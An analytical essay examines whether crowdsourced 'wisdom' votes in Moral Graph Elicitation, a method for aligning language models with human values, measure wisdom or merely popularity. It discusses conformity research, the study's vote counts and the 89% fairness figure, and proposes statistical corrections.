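# Separating judgments of wisdom from popularity in crowdsourced moral assessments

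## How does a crowd judge which of two values is wiser?

Crowdsourced moral assessment means collecting moral judgments from many people and combining them into one result. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can use it to decide how a model should answer when a user asks about an abortion or a disobedient child. Often a small group decides, with paid raters comparing pairs of answers or a company writing a list of principles for the model to follow. In a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public instead proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals.

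*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE), a procedure that asks people which of two values is wiser in a given situation. The answers form a network, the moral graph, in which an arrow from value A to value B records broad agreement that B is wiser. A developer could then train a model to act on the values that the arrows lead to. But the graph is built from votes, and people can vote "wiser" for reasons that have little to do with wisdom. Following one participant through the procedure shows where those reasons could affect the result.

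### From an interview to a values card

OpenAI funded the trial, which took place in 2023. The team recruited 500 Americans through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and matched them to the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In the first, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used.

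Suppose a participant picks the parenting question and types that the boy needs discipline. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then tries to find a value behind that reply. Klingefjord and colleagues take a fairly strict definition of a value from the philosopher Charles Taylor. It is a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that matters to them in itself, not only as a means. They give the example of choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with a dear friend. You might want the restaurant to be open and to allow the intimacy you want with your friend. Both are criteria, but only the second is a value.

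The chatbot asks what the participant pays attention to when making this sort of choice. If the participant offers a rule or a slogan, it asks what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If the participant gets stuck, it asks for a story from their own life or about somebody they admire. Once it has a list of what the participant attends to, it checks that these things matter in themselves, and a second prompt turns the list into a values card with a title, a short summary and the list itself. The participant can edit the card until it seems right. In the trial, 97% of participants produced a card, and the median participant finished the whole procedure in 15 minutes.

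The list of what a person attends to is the part of a values card that counts. In a short talk about the paper *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord told his audience to ignore the card's title and summary. People who all say they value honesty may attend to quite different things. One notices whether the words feel right in the body, another whether a listener could take them to mean something stronger, and a third whether the evidence supports them. Under MGE, these are three separate values, each with its own card.

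Our participant might end up with "Inspiring Discipline", a card from the trial. A person who holds this value attends to inspiring examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action.

The card a participant ends up with may be in someone else's words. Before showing a new card, the software compares it with the cards already in the pool. If a prompt-based check finds that an existing card expresses the same value, the participant sees that card instead and rates how well it fits. The test for sameness, as written, is strict: people following either card would have to attend to exactly the same things. When the team asked afterwards, 95% of participants felt that the merged card represented them well. Merging reduced about 500 interviews to 85 values.

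The paper includes one complete interview, which the chatbot shaped heavily. The participant, who chose the abortion question, began by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that abortion is murder. The chatbot asked for personal experiences, and the participant described a pregnancy scare in college. After several rounds, the chatbot produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users keep to their religious beliefs. The participant first agreed, then objected that other religions were false and that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate the participant's own faith. The chatbot asked twice more whether the card was acceptable. The participant finally answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value. The transcript contains no card rewritten to include that restriction.

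The team had seen a risk of this kind before the trial. In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, a design published in August 2023 by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group behind MGE, Edelman and Klingefjord worried that the chatbot might end up "leading the witness" by inspiring cards that do not express a person's true position. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) write more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that, after a long dialogue with a model, it is hard to separate what people would have reported unprompted from what the model suggested and they accepted. They raise this against methods that store values as free text, and they present MGE as an improvement because its cards have a fixed structure. But an MGE card also comes out of a long dialogue with a model, so I doubt the structure alone removes the problem.

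### Three stories and a question

After the interview, the participant reads three short stories. Each is about a person who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and both values come from cards that participants produced. GPT-4 writes these transition stories while the study runs. It is first prompted to group cards that could be less wise and wiser versions of each other. For each pair, it then answers a series of questions about what both values were really about, what became clearer about the first one, and how each item on the first value's list changes under the new value.

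One pair in the trial went from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", for the context "When motivation is an issue". The curiosity card lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. GPT-4 proposed that discipline had really been about achievement and personal growth, which curiosity can drive more powerfully than discipline alone. It then turned this into a first-person story about someone who used to believe in discipline, pushed through routines and followed role models, but often felt exhausted and uninspired. The narrator's eyes lit up during a chat with a friend about astronomy, and hours of happy, unforced reading followed. The narrator concludes that curiosity leads to growth in a more enjoyable and sustainable way.

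This story is about an adult who discovers a hobby. It does not mention a child or homework, and the rater has to apply its lesson to a ten-year-old who will not leave his computer.

The software chooses each participant's three stories to be close in meaning to the value they have just spent several minutes putting into words. It represents the text of each card as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then sorts by cosine distance, which for two lists a and b is 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|). This distance is close to 0 when the lists point in nearly the same direction and grows as they diverge. Choosing similar stories makes the question easier to understand, but it also means the people who vote on a given pair are not a random sample of the 500.

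With the story and both cards on the screen, the participant answers one question: did the person in the story become wiser?

### What "wiser" means here

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" for a person in a given context. One value is wiser than another if, once the person has learned to choose by the first, they no longer need to choose by the second. This can happen because the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, an idea the team takes from Taylor, or because it balances the old one against other things that matter, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Edelman and colleagues illustrate balancing with honesty and tact. Someone torn between the two may arrive at respect for the person they are talking to, which explains when each should come first.

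The definition doesn't rely on an ultimate moral principle. People only have to show that moving from one particular value to another is a gain for someone who makes that move, not that a value such as curiosity is good according to utilitarianism or the categorical imperative.

The question is also more demanding than it looks. "Igniting Curiosity" is wiser than "Inspiring Discipline" only if a parent can stop thinking about discipline whenever motivation is the problem, because attending to curiosity is now enough. A parent could like curiosity far more and still answer no because they think some homework is dull however it is presented. Someone else might have no wish to live by curiosity but still agree that the narrator learned something.

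Moving to a value that serves a different good, which the team calls a shift in focus, does not count either. Participants in the trial also produced a value about fostering a healthy family environment. A person who moves from curiosity to that value has decided that another good matters more. Discipline and curiosity, by contrast, are supposed to be ways to reach the same good, a sense of achievement, with curiosity the more effective of the two. The distinction depends on how one describes the shared good, and in this procedure GPT-4 writes that description before any participant votes.

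Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stories to convey this definition to raters, but concede in a footnote that raters may still mean something else by "wiser". *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report on the same trial, stresses that the team did not ask participants which value they liked more. It also calls the wisdom question a proxy for the judgment the team wanted, that the second value is more comprehensive than the first.

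### How votes become arrows

The two accounts of the trial differ on what happens next. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, participants can answer yes, no or not sure, and an arrow forms if a majority agree that one value is wiser than the other in that context. They do not specify whether this means a majority of all answers or only of the yes and no answers.

In 2023, the Meaning Alignment Institute described four answers a rater can give about a change from one value to another: it is an increase in wisdom, a decrease, a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the rater is unsure. The team keeps an arrow between two values only if most voters favor it. It discards the arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, a measure of how evenly responses spread over the options. If p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the four answers,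 entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when the answers split evenly.

In an invented example, 20 people judge the discipline story. Eleven see a gain in wisdom, and the other nine split equally among the three remaining answers. The arrow forms under the simple majority rule, but the entropy of the votes is about 1.7 out of a possible 2, so the arrow might well fail the stricter rule. With 17 votes for a gain and one for each of the other answers, entropy drops to about 0.85. Neither text gives the team's entropy cutoff, and the report refers readers to the project's code for such details.

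The set of answers offered to raters may matter more than the threshold. A rater who answers with a plain "no" may think the narrator became more foolish or just took up a new interest, two opinions that the definition of wisdom is meant to distinguish. The four-answer version records these separately, while the three-answer version merges them, so anyone reanalyzing the votes would need to know which version the participants saw.

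The totals are also hard to reconcile. Klingefjord and colleagues report a finished graph of 85 values and 100 arrows, and say they had to leave out about 4% of conflicts. The Meaning Alignment Institute counted 71 potential arrows with enough votes to consider, and dropped two because people disagreed about the direction. Neither account explains how the 71 potential arrows relate to the 100 in the finished graph.

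Each arrow is based on few people's votes. If all 500 participants judged three stories and each vote counted towards one arrow, there were at most 1,500 votes. That is an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows, so eight people would be a majority on an average arrow. The paper doesn't report this average, which is calculated here from its published totals.

### Why not pick the most popular value?

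Klingefjord and colleagues have two main objections to letting people vote for values directly, although it would be much simpler. The first is that values depend on circumstances. A value that suits a single person in a city may not suit someone with a family of twelve in a small town. Counting the votes for each value discards what people know about the circumstances it suits.

Their other objection is that people revise their values over a lifetime, as they meet new situations and notice things they had missed. At any given moment, the people who have learned the most about some part of life may be a small minority. Choosing the most popular value, an average, or even the value with the broadest support across opposing groups would then mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge".

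In its 2023 design, the Meaning Alignment Institute suggested that a doctor with an exceptional bedside manner, or a counselor, rabbi or pastor used to consoling children, might have wiser values than most participants. Few participants would come up with such a person's value themselves, but many might recognize it as wiser than their own after reading it. The institute said it hoped the data would confirm this but was not certain. If the data do, the procedure can find expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are, and a larger crowd should yield wiser values, whereas ordinary voting tends to drift towards the average opinion as more people join.

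Counting only direct votes would give the result the most democratic legitimacy. In the trial, the team accepted some loss of that legitimacy and treated endorsements as a chain, using PageRank, a method that gives more weight to arrows from high-scoring values. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote can count for Carla's value too, since Alice has already deferred to Betty on this matter.

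The method still relies on majorities, but they judge the arrows between values rather than the values themselves. A value that hardly anyone holds can come out on top, but only if most of the people who read a story about it say that the person in the story became wiser. The claim that the method separates wisdom from popularity therefore holds only to the extent that those people were actually judging wisdom.

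### Other ways to explain a vote

A participant who reads the astronomy story and answers yes may have seen that curiosity does everything discipline was meant to do, and does it better. But the same answer could have at least four other causes.

A rater may judge a value wiser simply because it is common. Someone who has heard from teachers, friends and magazines that children learn best when they are interested will find the narrator's conclusion familiar, and familiar ideas can seem wise. The vote then reflects what the rater thinks is the accepted view, and a moral graph made of such votes would measure popularity, which it was meant to avoid.

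The value being judged may also be the rater's own. The software favors stories close to the participant's card, so people often judge values much like the one they have just described and approved. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected some groups to claim their own value as the more comprehensive one to protect their interests, and hoped this would show up as cycles of arrows in the graph. Cycles would reveal two groups voting for opposite values, but not a single large group voting for its own value unopposed. Although 89% of participants accepted where their own card ended up, this does not settle whether raters favored their own values, since participants were then assessing a finished graph.

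A third possibility is that the rater says yes to most things, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. A question like "did this person become wiser?" encourages it, and even a modest amount can decide whether an arrow gets a majority. Suppose that 30% of raters would say yes to any story, that the rest answer sincerely, and that nobody is unsure. A majority then requires a yes from only about 29% of the sincere raters, because 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.29 is just over one half. These percentages are illustrative, and the real rate of automatic agreement in the trial is unknown. The four-answer format would leave less room for this habit than a plain yes or no.

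Finally, participants may have been persuaded by the writing. The narrator of the astronomy story is worn out under the old value and delighted under the new one, and curiosity never has a downside. The cards are also uneven. Three of the four items on the discipline card more or less repeat its title, while the curiosity card describes eyes lighting up, an image that reappears at the story's turning point. Klingefjord and colleagues list this as a limitation, noting that GPT-4 is good at making transitions plausible and calling for more work on how far a convincing story can sway people. When one of them announced the paper on the discussion site LessWrong, in *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a reader's first question was whether the team had data on what happens when the process changes in sensible ways. The paper doesn't compare different stories for the same pair of values.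 It suggests replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own interviews. The model would then no longer invent the stories, but some people would still tell theirs better than others.

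## Do people call a value wiser because it is common?

Suppose the values that receive the most arrows in a moral graph are also the values most people already hold. A value may be common because it is wise, since people tend to drop ways of living that serve them badly and copy ones that work. Raters may also call a value wise because it is common. Or schools and churches may have taught it to half the country, which would bring it both followers and votes. Each explanation predicts the same correlation, so the correlation alone would not show that raters had voted for popularity.

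In the data behind *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, people rated 150 behaviors, each in a particular setting. They rated behaviors as more appropriate when they saw them as more common, with a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers note that the influence could run in either direction, since norms affect what people do and what people do affects their idea of the norm. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, found a similar pattern among more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated eight questionable behaviors such as cheating on taxes. The link was somewhat stronger among less religious people. The team had predicted this, reasoning that people without a religious authority to consult rely more on what others do. This difference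 suggests that commonness may influence judgment, but religious and less religious people differ in many other ways.

To test whether popularity itself affects how people vote, an experimenter has to change only how common something appears.

### Experiments that change how common an act looks

Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments on whether people judge acts, rather than values, to be more moral when they are common. Participants watched other people play a public goods game. In the game, as Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes it, each player receives some money and either invests it for the whole group's benefit or keeps it. After every round, the participants judged the choices as morally right or wrong and said whether the players who made them should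 lose some of their gains. The experimenters varied how many players were generous and how many selfish.

Participants always thought better of generosity than of selfishness. But they judged either behavior as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players did it than when few did. They also judged common behavior faster. The prevalence of selfishness also affected whether participants would spend their own money to punish it.

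One could object that commonness changes the act itself in this game. Keeping your money when everyone else keeps theirs is partly self-defense, while keeping it in a generous group is freeloading, so a sensible judge might be more lenient in the first case. The results for generosity are harder to explain this way. Giving when nobody else gives costs the giver more and earns nothing back, so it should look more admirable when it is rare, but participants judged it less admirable.

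*Common Actions Normalize Inequality in Third-party Morality*, a preprint reporting three experiments with 905 participants, extends the finding to unfair outcomes. The researchers varied how common an action was and how unequal its payoffs were. Participants judged the same gap in payoffs less harshly when it came from a common action than from a rare one. In the third experiment, they also had less desire to punish it when the action was common.

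A vote on a website resembles an online experiment more than it resembles a game. In the experiment, American participants read one of two stories and rated how wrong the act was, from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable). In one story, a family eats its dead dog. In the other, passengers sacrifice an injured man to save a sinking lifeboat. Some readers first learned that 58 earlier participants had condemned the act, others learned that 58 had found it acceptable, and a control group saw no count. Both counts were true. Average ratings for the dog story were 7.09 after the condemning count and 5.80 after the accepting one. For the lifeboat story, they were 6.08 and 4.82. These gaps are about 0.4 standard deviations, which is modest but could easily swing a close vote. Neither count moved ratings reliably away from the control group's. It is striking that readers responded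 at all, because nobody told them how many people had taken the survey, so 58 could have been nearly everyone or hardly anyone.

The readers learned what others thought of the act, while the participants watching the public goods game learned what others did. These two kinds of information are easily mixed. Jago (2020), in *What Others Want and How We Evaluate Them*, tried to separate them in several studies and found that the frequency of a behavior had only a very small effect on moral judgment. He argues that earlier studies reporting larger effects may not have separated frequency from approval, since people who hear that everybody does something may assume that everybody thinks it is fine. In his studies, other people's behavior mattered more when participants saw those people as a morally relevant comparison group.

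If Jago is right, what a rater in MGE believes about other people matters a good deal. Believing that "most parents rely on discipline" may not change a rater's vote, but believing that "most good parents have moved on from discipline" may lead a rater to vote for curiosity without thinking about the story. None of these experiments had participants judge whether a person became wiser by changing values, so they show that the effect is possible in wisdom votes, but not how large it is.

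### What happens when others answer first

In a second group of experiments, participants face the majority in person. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. About 75% of participants followed the actors at least once. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists describe such experiments, highlights the less famous finding that about 68% of answers were independent on the trials where the actors were wrong, and that some participants never gave in.

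Asch's method also produces conformity on moral questions. Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska, who cite earlier findings of moral conformity by Kundu and Cummins among others, ran a version over Zoom with 120 participants. Their dilemmas asked whether to sacrifice someone for the sake of others. Some participants answered alone, and others answered in a virtual room with strangers whom the experimenters had told how to answer. The strangers' answers influenced participants on half of the dilemmas and in the overall results. In *The effects of individual moral inclinations on group moral conformity*, Marton-Alper, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory showed 363 online participants other people's ratings after the participants had given their own. The participants tended to move towards the group.

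In MGE, nobody sees anyone else's vote before casting their own, so voters have little reason to fear disapproval. But people also follow majorities because they take other people's answers as evidence, especially when a question is hard. *Moral conformity in a digital world* does not establish which of these motives led to the conformity it reports. The distinction is important for wisdom votes, since someone who votes alone can still reason that curiosity must be wiser because so many sensible people seem to believe in it.

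Judging a value wiser because it is common isn't foolish, but it makes the crowd less useful. If 15 raters, roughly the average number of votes per arrow in the trial, each have a 60% chance of judging a pair correctly and decide independently, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If all 15 instead vote for what they suppose most people think, and that shared supposition is right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, so the 15 votes carry no more information than one.

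People defer to others more on some questions than on others. Hornsey and colleagues (2003) found that people sometimes conform less when they have a strong moral basis for their attitude. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) found a similar pattern in 132 preschoolers who watched two other children consistently give bad answers. The preschoolers followed them on moral questions, but less than on questions of social convention. So a rater with firm convictions about abortion may ignore what everyone else thinks about it, but may still be influenced by others when judging a stranger's change of heart over homework.

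How strongly people conform also depends on what the majority believes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes an earlier series of dilemmas in which people conformed strongly to majorities that stood by a moral rule, such as not killing, and less to majorities that chose whatever saved the most lives. The researchers who ran that series suspected that people distrust those who reason only from consequences. Subtracting the same amount for popularity from every value would therefore correct some values too much and others too little.

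### How popularity gets in without a visible count

A common value could do better in MGE even if no rater considered how common it was, because the software shows it to more people.

Suppose that after merging, 40 participants have the discipline card and four have a card about letting a child be bored. Participants read stories close to their own value, so roughly ten times as many people will see the stories near the discipline card. The Meaning Alignment Institute considered only pairs with enough votes, so a pair of rare values far from any popular one might never qualify. If GPT-4 paired a rare value with a popular one, that pair would be more likely to qualify.

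A value can also score higher because it appears in more stories. Suppose two values are equally convincing, and each wins an arrow in 60% of the stories that present it as the wiser one. If the first value appears in ten such stories and the second in two, the first will win 6 arrows on average and the second 1.2. PageRank doesn't only count arrows, but all else being equal, the first value will score higher. GPT-4 wrote stories throughout the trial, so values that entered the pool early had more time to appear in them. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report how many stories each value appeared in, so we can't tell how much this affected their graph. A reanalysis could compare how often each value won an arrow as a share of the stories that presented it as wiser. A new trial could also give every pair the same number of randomly chosen raters.

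In another step of the trial, separate from the stories, popularity directly influenced what participants saw. They chose from six cards the values they thought it wise to apply to their question. The software took the 12 cards with the most votes per showing and the 12 newest, then kept the six closest to the participant's own value. Counting votes per showing is fairer than counting total votes, because a card gains nothing from being shown more often. But a card that does badly in its first few showings drops out of the top 12, soon stops being new, and then has no way to return. If the software drew on all 85 final values, at least 61 of them would have been ineligible for selection at the end.

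Klingefjord and colleagues used this step to test whether values carry over to new situations. Participants chose 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own question and 38.3% of those from other questions. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalize. But participants may have picked cards that sound good for any question, and half of the pool was cards that earlier participants had liked.

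Repetition can also change a moral judgment by itself. In *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation*, participants rated acts of corporate wrongdoing, some of which they had already seen several times in news items or posts. In one of the main experiments and two supplementary ones, they condemned the repeated acts less. The researchers think repetition dulls the emotional reaction, although it can also signal that an act has become infamous, which makes people condemn it more. An MGE participant reads only three stories, so little is repeated within a session. Familiarity would more likely come from years of hearing that children should follow their passions.

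One result from the trial seems to separate wisdom from popularity. Klingefjord and colleagues used a prompt to find 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value in them, appearing in 22% of the conversations. As the team added more votes to the graph, this value rose in the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. So the two rankings can differ, and here PageRank favored the value associated with experience. But this is a single value, and the result doesn't show why people voted for the arrows leading to it. If raters had endorsed those changes because autonomy is a familiar American ideal, the PageRank ranking would have reflected that familiarity too.

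### Taking popularity out of a wisdom vote

A regression can estimate how a vote depends on several things at once. For wisdom votes, a reasonable version would be

ln(p / (1 − p)) = W + a·N + b·O + c·(Cₙ − Cₒ) + R

Here p is the probability that a particular rater says the person in the story became wiser. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which is 0 when yes and no are equally likely. N is 1 if the rater holds the new value and 0 otherwise, and O is the same for the old value. Cₙ and Cₒ are how common the rater thinks each value is, and R is the rater's general tendency to say yes. Each pair of values in its context has its own W, which is the log odds of a yes from a rater who has an average tendency to say yes, holds neither value, and thinks both are equally common.

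The trial already recorded which value each participant holds. N and O have to be in the equation because a common value has many holders, and if they favor it out of attachment, the regression would otherwise mistake this for an effect of popularity. The missing data are the raters' beliefs about commonness. After the last story, the software could ask, "Out of 100 people, how many would choose by this value?" Asking earlier would put popularity into the rater's mind just before the vote. (Some methods also use such predictions to combine the votes themselves.)

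In an invented example, 100 raters read about a person who moves from discipline to curiosity. None of the raters holds either value, and all are equally inclined to say yes. Of the 100, 70 say the person became wiser.

| What the rater believes | Raters | Yes votes | Share of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity is more common | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Both are equally common | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Curiosity is less common | 10 | 3 | 30% |

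For simplicity, the regression predicts the share of yes votes directly, with the three beliefs scored as 1, 0 and −1. The best-fitting line is 0.55 + 0.25 × belief, so each step up in perceived commonness adds 25 percentage points. Without the effect of perceived popularity, curiosity leads 55 to 45 rather than 70 to 30. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for that 55% is roughly 43% to 67%, so curiosity may have no lead.

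If the same 70 votes had been split as 49 of 70, 14 of 20 and 7 of 10, the share would be 70% in every row. Perceived popularity would then explain none of curiosity's lead. MGE draws the same arrow in both cases.

The calculation assumes that beliefs about commonness influence votes and not the reverse. But someone who finds curiosity wise may conclude that most people do too. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that participants readily infer what is right from what is common, and vice versa, and that they mix the two up when recalling them. If voters also infer that a value is common because they find it wise, the regression removes some real judgments of wisdom along with the effect of popularity, and 55% is too low.

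A randomized experiment avoids this problem. The software could tell some raters, truthfully, how many people in one group hold the new value, and tell others the figure for a group where it is rarer. Raters would be assigned a figure at random, as in the story about the dog, so any difference in votes would be the effect of the information. It would help to say which group each figure describes, since Jago's results suggest that people give some groups more weight than others. A third set of raters would see no figure, because the aim is to correct votes cast under normal conditions.

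R is hard to estimate from three stories. If sincere raters say yes to half of all stories, one in eight will say yes to all three by chance, or about 62 of the trial's 500 participants. Their answers would look the same as those of people who agree with everything. To tell the two groups apart, each rater would have to judge more stories, including some in which the change is plainly for the worse.

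### Broad appeal and the Community Notes model

Another way to look past raw popularity is to ask whether a value appeals to people who usually disagree. Klingefjord and colleagues mention Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) in which users attach notes to misleading posts and other users rate them. To be shown, a note needs "helpful" ratings from people with different viewpoints, not just a large number of ratings. This principle is known as bridging.

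The core model predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

The first term, μ, is the average level of all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous this user is, much like R in the regression above. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Nobody labels users as left or right; the model infers the scale from which users tend to like and dislike the same notes. The product fᵤ · fₙ raises the predicted rating when the user and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and generosity, and it determines whether the public sees the note. The fitting procedure also penalizes large values of iₙ more than large values of fₙ, so a note gets a high iₙ only when viewpoint can't explain its ratings.

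Suppose that 75 users have a viewpoint of +1 and 25 have −1, that μ is 0.4, and that all are equally generous. One note averages 0.8 among the larger group and 0 among the smaller. Another averages 0.6 in both groups. Both notes average 0.6 overall. Ignoring the penalties, the first has an fₙ of 0.4 and a general helpfulness, iₙ, of 0, while the second has an fₙ of 0 and an iₙ of 0.2.

If applied to stories instead of notes, the same model could flag an arrow that depends on one faction's votes. The trial has too little data for this. Fitting the model would require estimating two numbers for each of 500 raters and 100 arrows, plus μ, which makes 1,201 numbers to estimate from at most 1,500 votes.

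The model removes only what divides people, so more votes would not turn broad appeal into wisdom. If parents of every political persuasion have heard the same advice about curiosity, their shared familiarity raises iₙ just as shared insight would. A well-written story or a mistake that both sides make raises it in the same way. Bridging also rewards statements too vague for anyone to dislike. Klingefjord and colleagues found "The AI should always do the right thing" among the principles that gained broad support in Collective Constitutional AI. People on both sides can agree to that without having learned anything about how to answer a parent whose son will not do his homework.

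## Do people endorse values wiser than their own?

Some wisdom votes are harder than others to attribute to popularity or loyalty. Suppose a participant spends several minutes explaining why discipline matters to them, then reads about someone who gave up discipline for curiosity and answers that this person became wiser. Habit and pride should both have pushed the participant to answer no. Courts similarly give weight to confessions because they hurt the people who make them.

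A vote for a value could be stronger evidence that the value is wiser when it comes from people who don't already hold it. Suppose, as an invented example, that people who hold discipline say curiosity is wiser 60% of the time when it is, and 15% of the time when it isn't. They are then four times as likely to say so if curiosity is wiser. People who already hold curiosity want it to win, so they might say it is wiser 90% of the time when it is, and 60% of the time when it isn't. They are then only 1.5 times as likely to say so if curiosity is wiser.

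The advantage shrinks if anything besides attachment affects the vote. If 30% of the discipline holders would vote yes on whatever the study showed them, the group's yes rates rise to 72% and about 41%, and the ratio drops from 4 to about 1.8.

Klingefjord and colleagues draw several conclusions from people's willingness to rank another value above their own. They infer that endorsements carry over at least one link of the chain that PageRank follows, and that participants who arrive with slogans can accept less ideological values. They even suggest that people could check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than they are. Much of the support for these claims comes from one figure, 89%.

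### What the 89% agreed to

The team showed participants their own value next to two neighbors in the finished graph, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. It then asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position, and 89% agreed it had.

Klingefjord and colleagues report the 89% figure for two different questions. In the abstract, it is the share of people who thought the final moral graph was fair. In an appendix, they write that they asked participants with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning, wiser value ahead of their own, and that participants did in 89% of cases. For this result they cite the section that describes the question about fair positions.

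Answers to the question about positions show only whether participants accepted those positions. People can call an election count fair and still think the better candidate lost. Similarly, a participant could believe that discipline is wiser than curiosity, see that most voters disagreed, and accept the card's position because the graph is supposed to show what voters thought. The other 11% are just as hard to interpret, since some may have felt their value deserved a lower place.

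Participants also had to judge two comparisons with one answer, and someone pleased that their value beat one neighbor might not have minded that it lost to the other. If a participant's value was at the top of its part of the graph, it had no wiser neighbor, so calling its position fair took no humility. The section on fair positions gives no separate figure for participants whose value had lost to another, although the appendix is only about them. The question covered only three of the 85 cards, although the abstract implies that participants judged the whole graph.

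The appendix also makes a stronger claim because it concerns the winning value in a branch of the graph, which may be several arrows above the participant's own. For example, the participant who wrote that abortion is murder ended up with the card "Religious Adherence". A prompt had rated this person's opening reply the most ideological of all replies to the abortion question. Under the winning value in the religious branch, "Faith-anchored personal growth", ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. This participant objected to encouraging any faith but Christianity, so ranking that value first would be a real concession. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report whether the participant did so. They write that ideological participants also thought the winning values deserved their place, but give no number for that group.

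They report that participants with ideological opening replies felt just as well represented by their values as everyone else. That is encouraging for the interview, but a person can feel well represented by a values card and still refuse to rank another card above it.

### Agreeing without changing one's mind

Even a participant who said outright that a neighboring value was wiser might not have changed their mind about anything important. Politeness is the simplest reason. Participants approved of nearly everything in the trial: 89.1% felt well represented by the process, 75.2% gained respect for the other participants, and 70.3% learned something about other people's values. One wrote to the team, "I'm honored to be part of this process." People in this mood will probably call their card's position fair unless something about it annoys them. (A general habit of saying yes needs its own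 test, in which other raters see the change in reverse.)

Participants also learned how others had voted before they were asked about fairness, which could encourage the kind of conformity that Marton-Alper and colleagues found. A better test would show participants the three cards without labels and ask them to rank the cards by wisdom. Three cards have six possible orders, so someone who guessed would match the graph about 17% of the time. A match rate far above that would be evidence that participants agree with the graph's order. The fairness question has no such baseline, because nobody knows what share of people would call a random position fair.

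Accepting a neighboring value in the graph as wiser may also require people to give up very little, because the way GPT-4 pairs cards for its stories tends to make neighbors similar. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute, participants agreed that a chatbot does better to help people find mentors or explore their options than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. Few people's sense of self depends on preferring the list, so giving it up shows good sense but not much independence from their own interests.

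Endorsement is hardest to interpret when the wiser value already contains the rater's own. In GPT-4's story about discipline and curiosity, the narrator realizes that examples and role models can come from curiosity as well as from discipline. A reader who values discipline therefore learns that they can keep their role models and sense of achievement, and lose only the exhaustion.

There is nothing wrong with accepting an offer like that, which is what MGE means by a wiser value. But the better a pair of values fits MGE's definition, the less the rater has to give up, and the less a yes suggests that they found their own value lacking. The argument that raters are voting against themselves works best for pairs in which the new card leaves out something the rater said was important. Since each card is a list, a researcher could count how many of the rater's items appear in the new one. If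 people accepted the new value about as often when items were missing, the votes could no longer be explained by the new value containing the old one, though politeness and easy agreement would still be possible explanations.

### Republicans and Democrats who agree on a third value

The Meaning Alignment Institute searched the trial's data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat had voted for different values but both judged the same third value wiser than the one they had voted for. The institute writes that there were many such cases. Its report links to the query and the results but doesn't include a count.

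These votes are better evidence than the fairness question, because participants answered the wisdom question itself and hadn't seen how anyone else voted. Party loyalty also can't easily explain the votes, at least when C is not a value that one party favors. It is less clear how much either person gave up. "Voted for value A" could mean that A came from the Republican's own interview, or only that they picked it from the six cards they saw in a separate step, and a value they only picked is easier to give up. The institute also describes the two parties' values as only "slightly different". Neither person compared C with the other's value, so the finding that both sides consider C wiser than A and B combines two separate judgments.

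The missing count is important because a search like this would find matches even if people voted at random. If the trial had 150 Republicans and 150 Democrats, and 40% of each group judged some value wiser than their own, there would be 60 such people on each side and 3,600 possible cross-party pairs. If each person endorsed a value picked at random from the 85, about one pair in 85 would match, or roughly 42 pairs. Real votes would produce more matches, since participants answering the same question see related stories. These figures are assumed, not taken from the trial, but they show that dozens of matches would not be surprising.

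A fairer analysis would also count how often one member of such a pair said yes to C and the other said no. The analyst could then randomly shuffle the party labels many times, repeating the count after each shuffle. If agreement between the parties is as common with the real labels as with the shuffled ones, party made no noticeable difference to the votes. That would support the institute's claim that people put aside their ideological affiliations, though both parties could still have liked C because it was familiar or well written.

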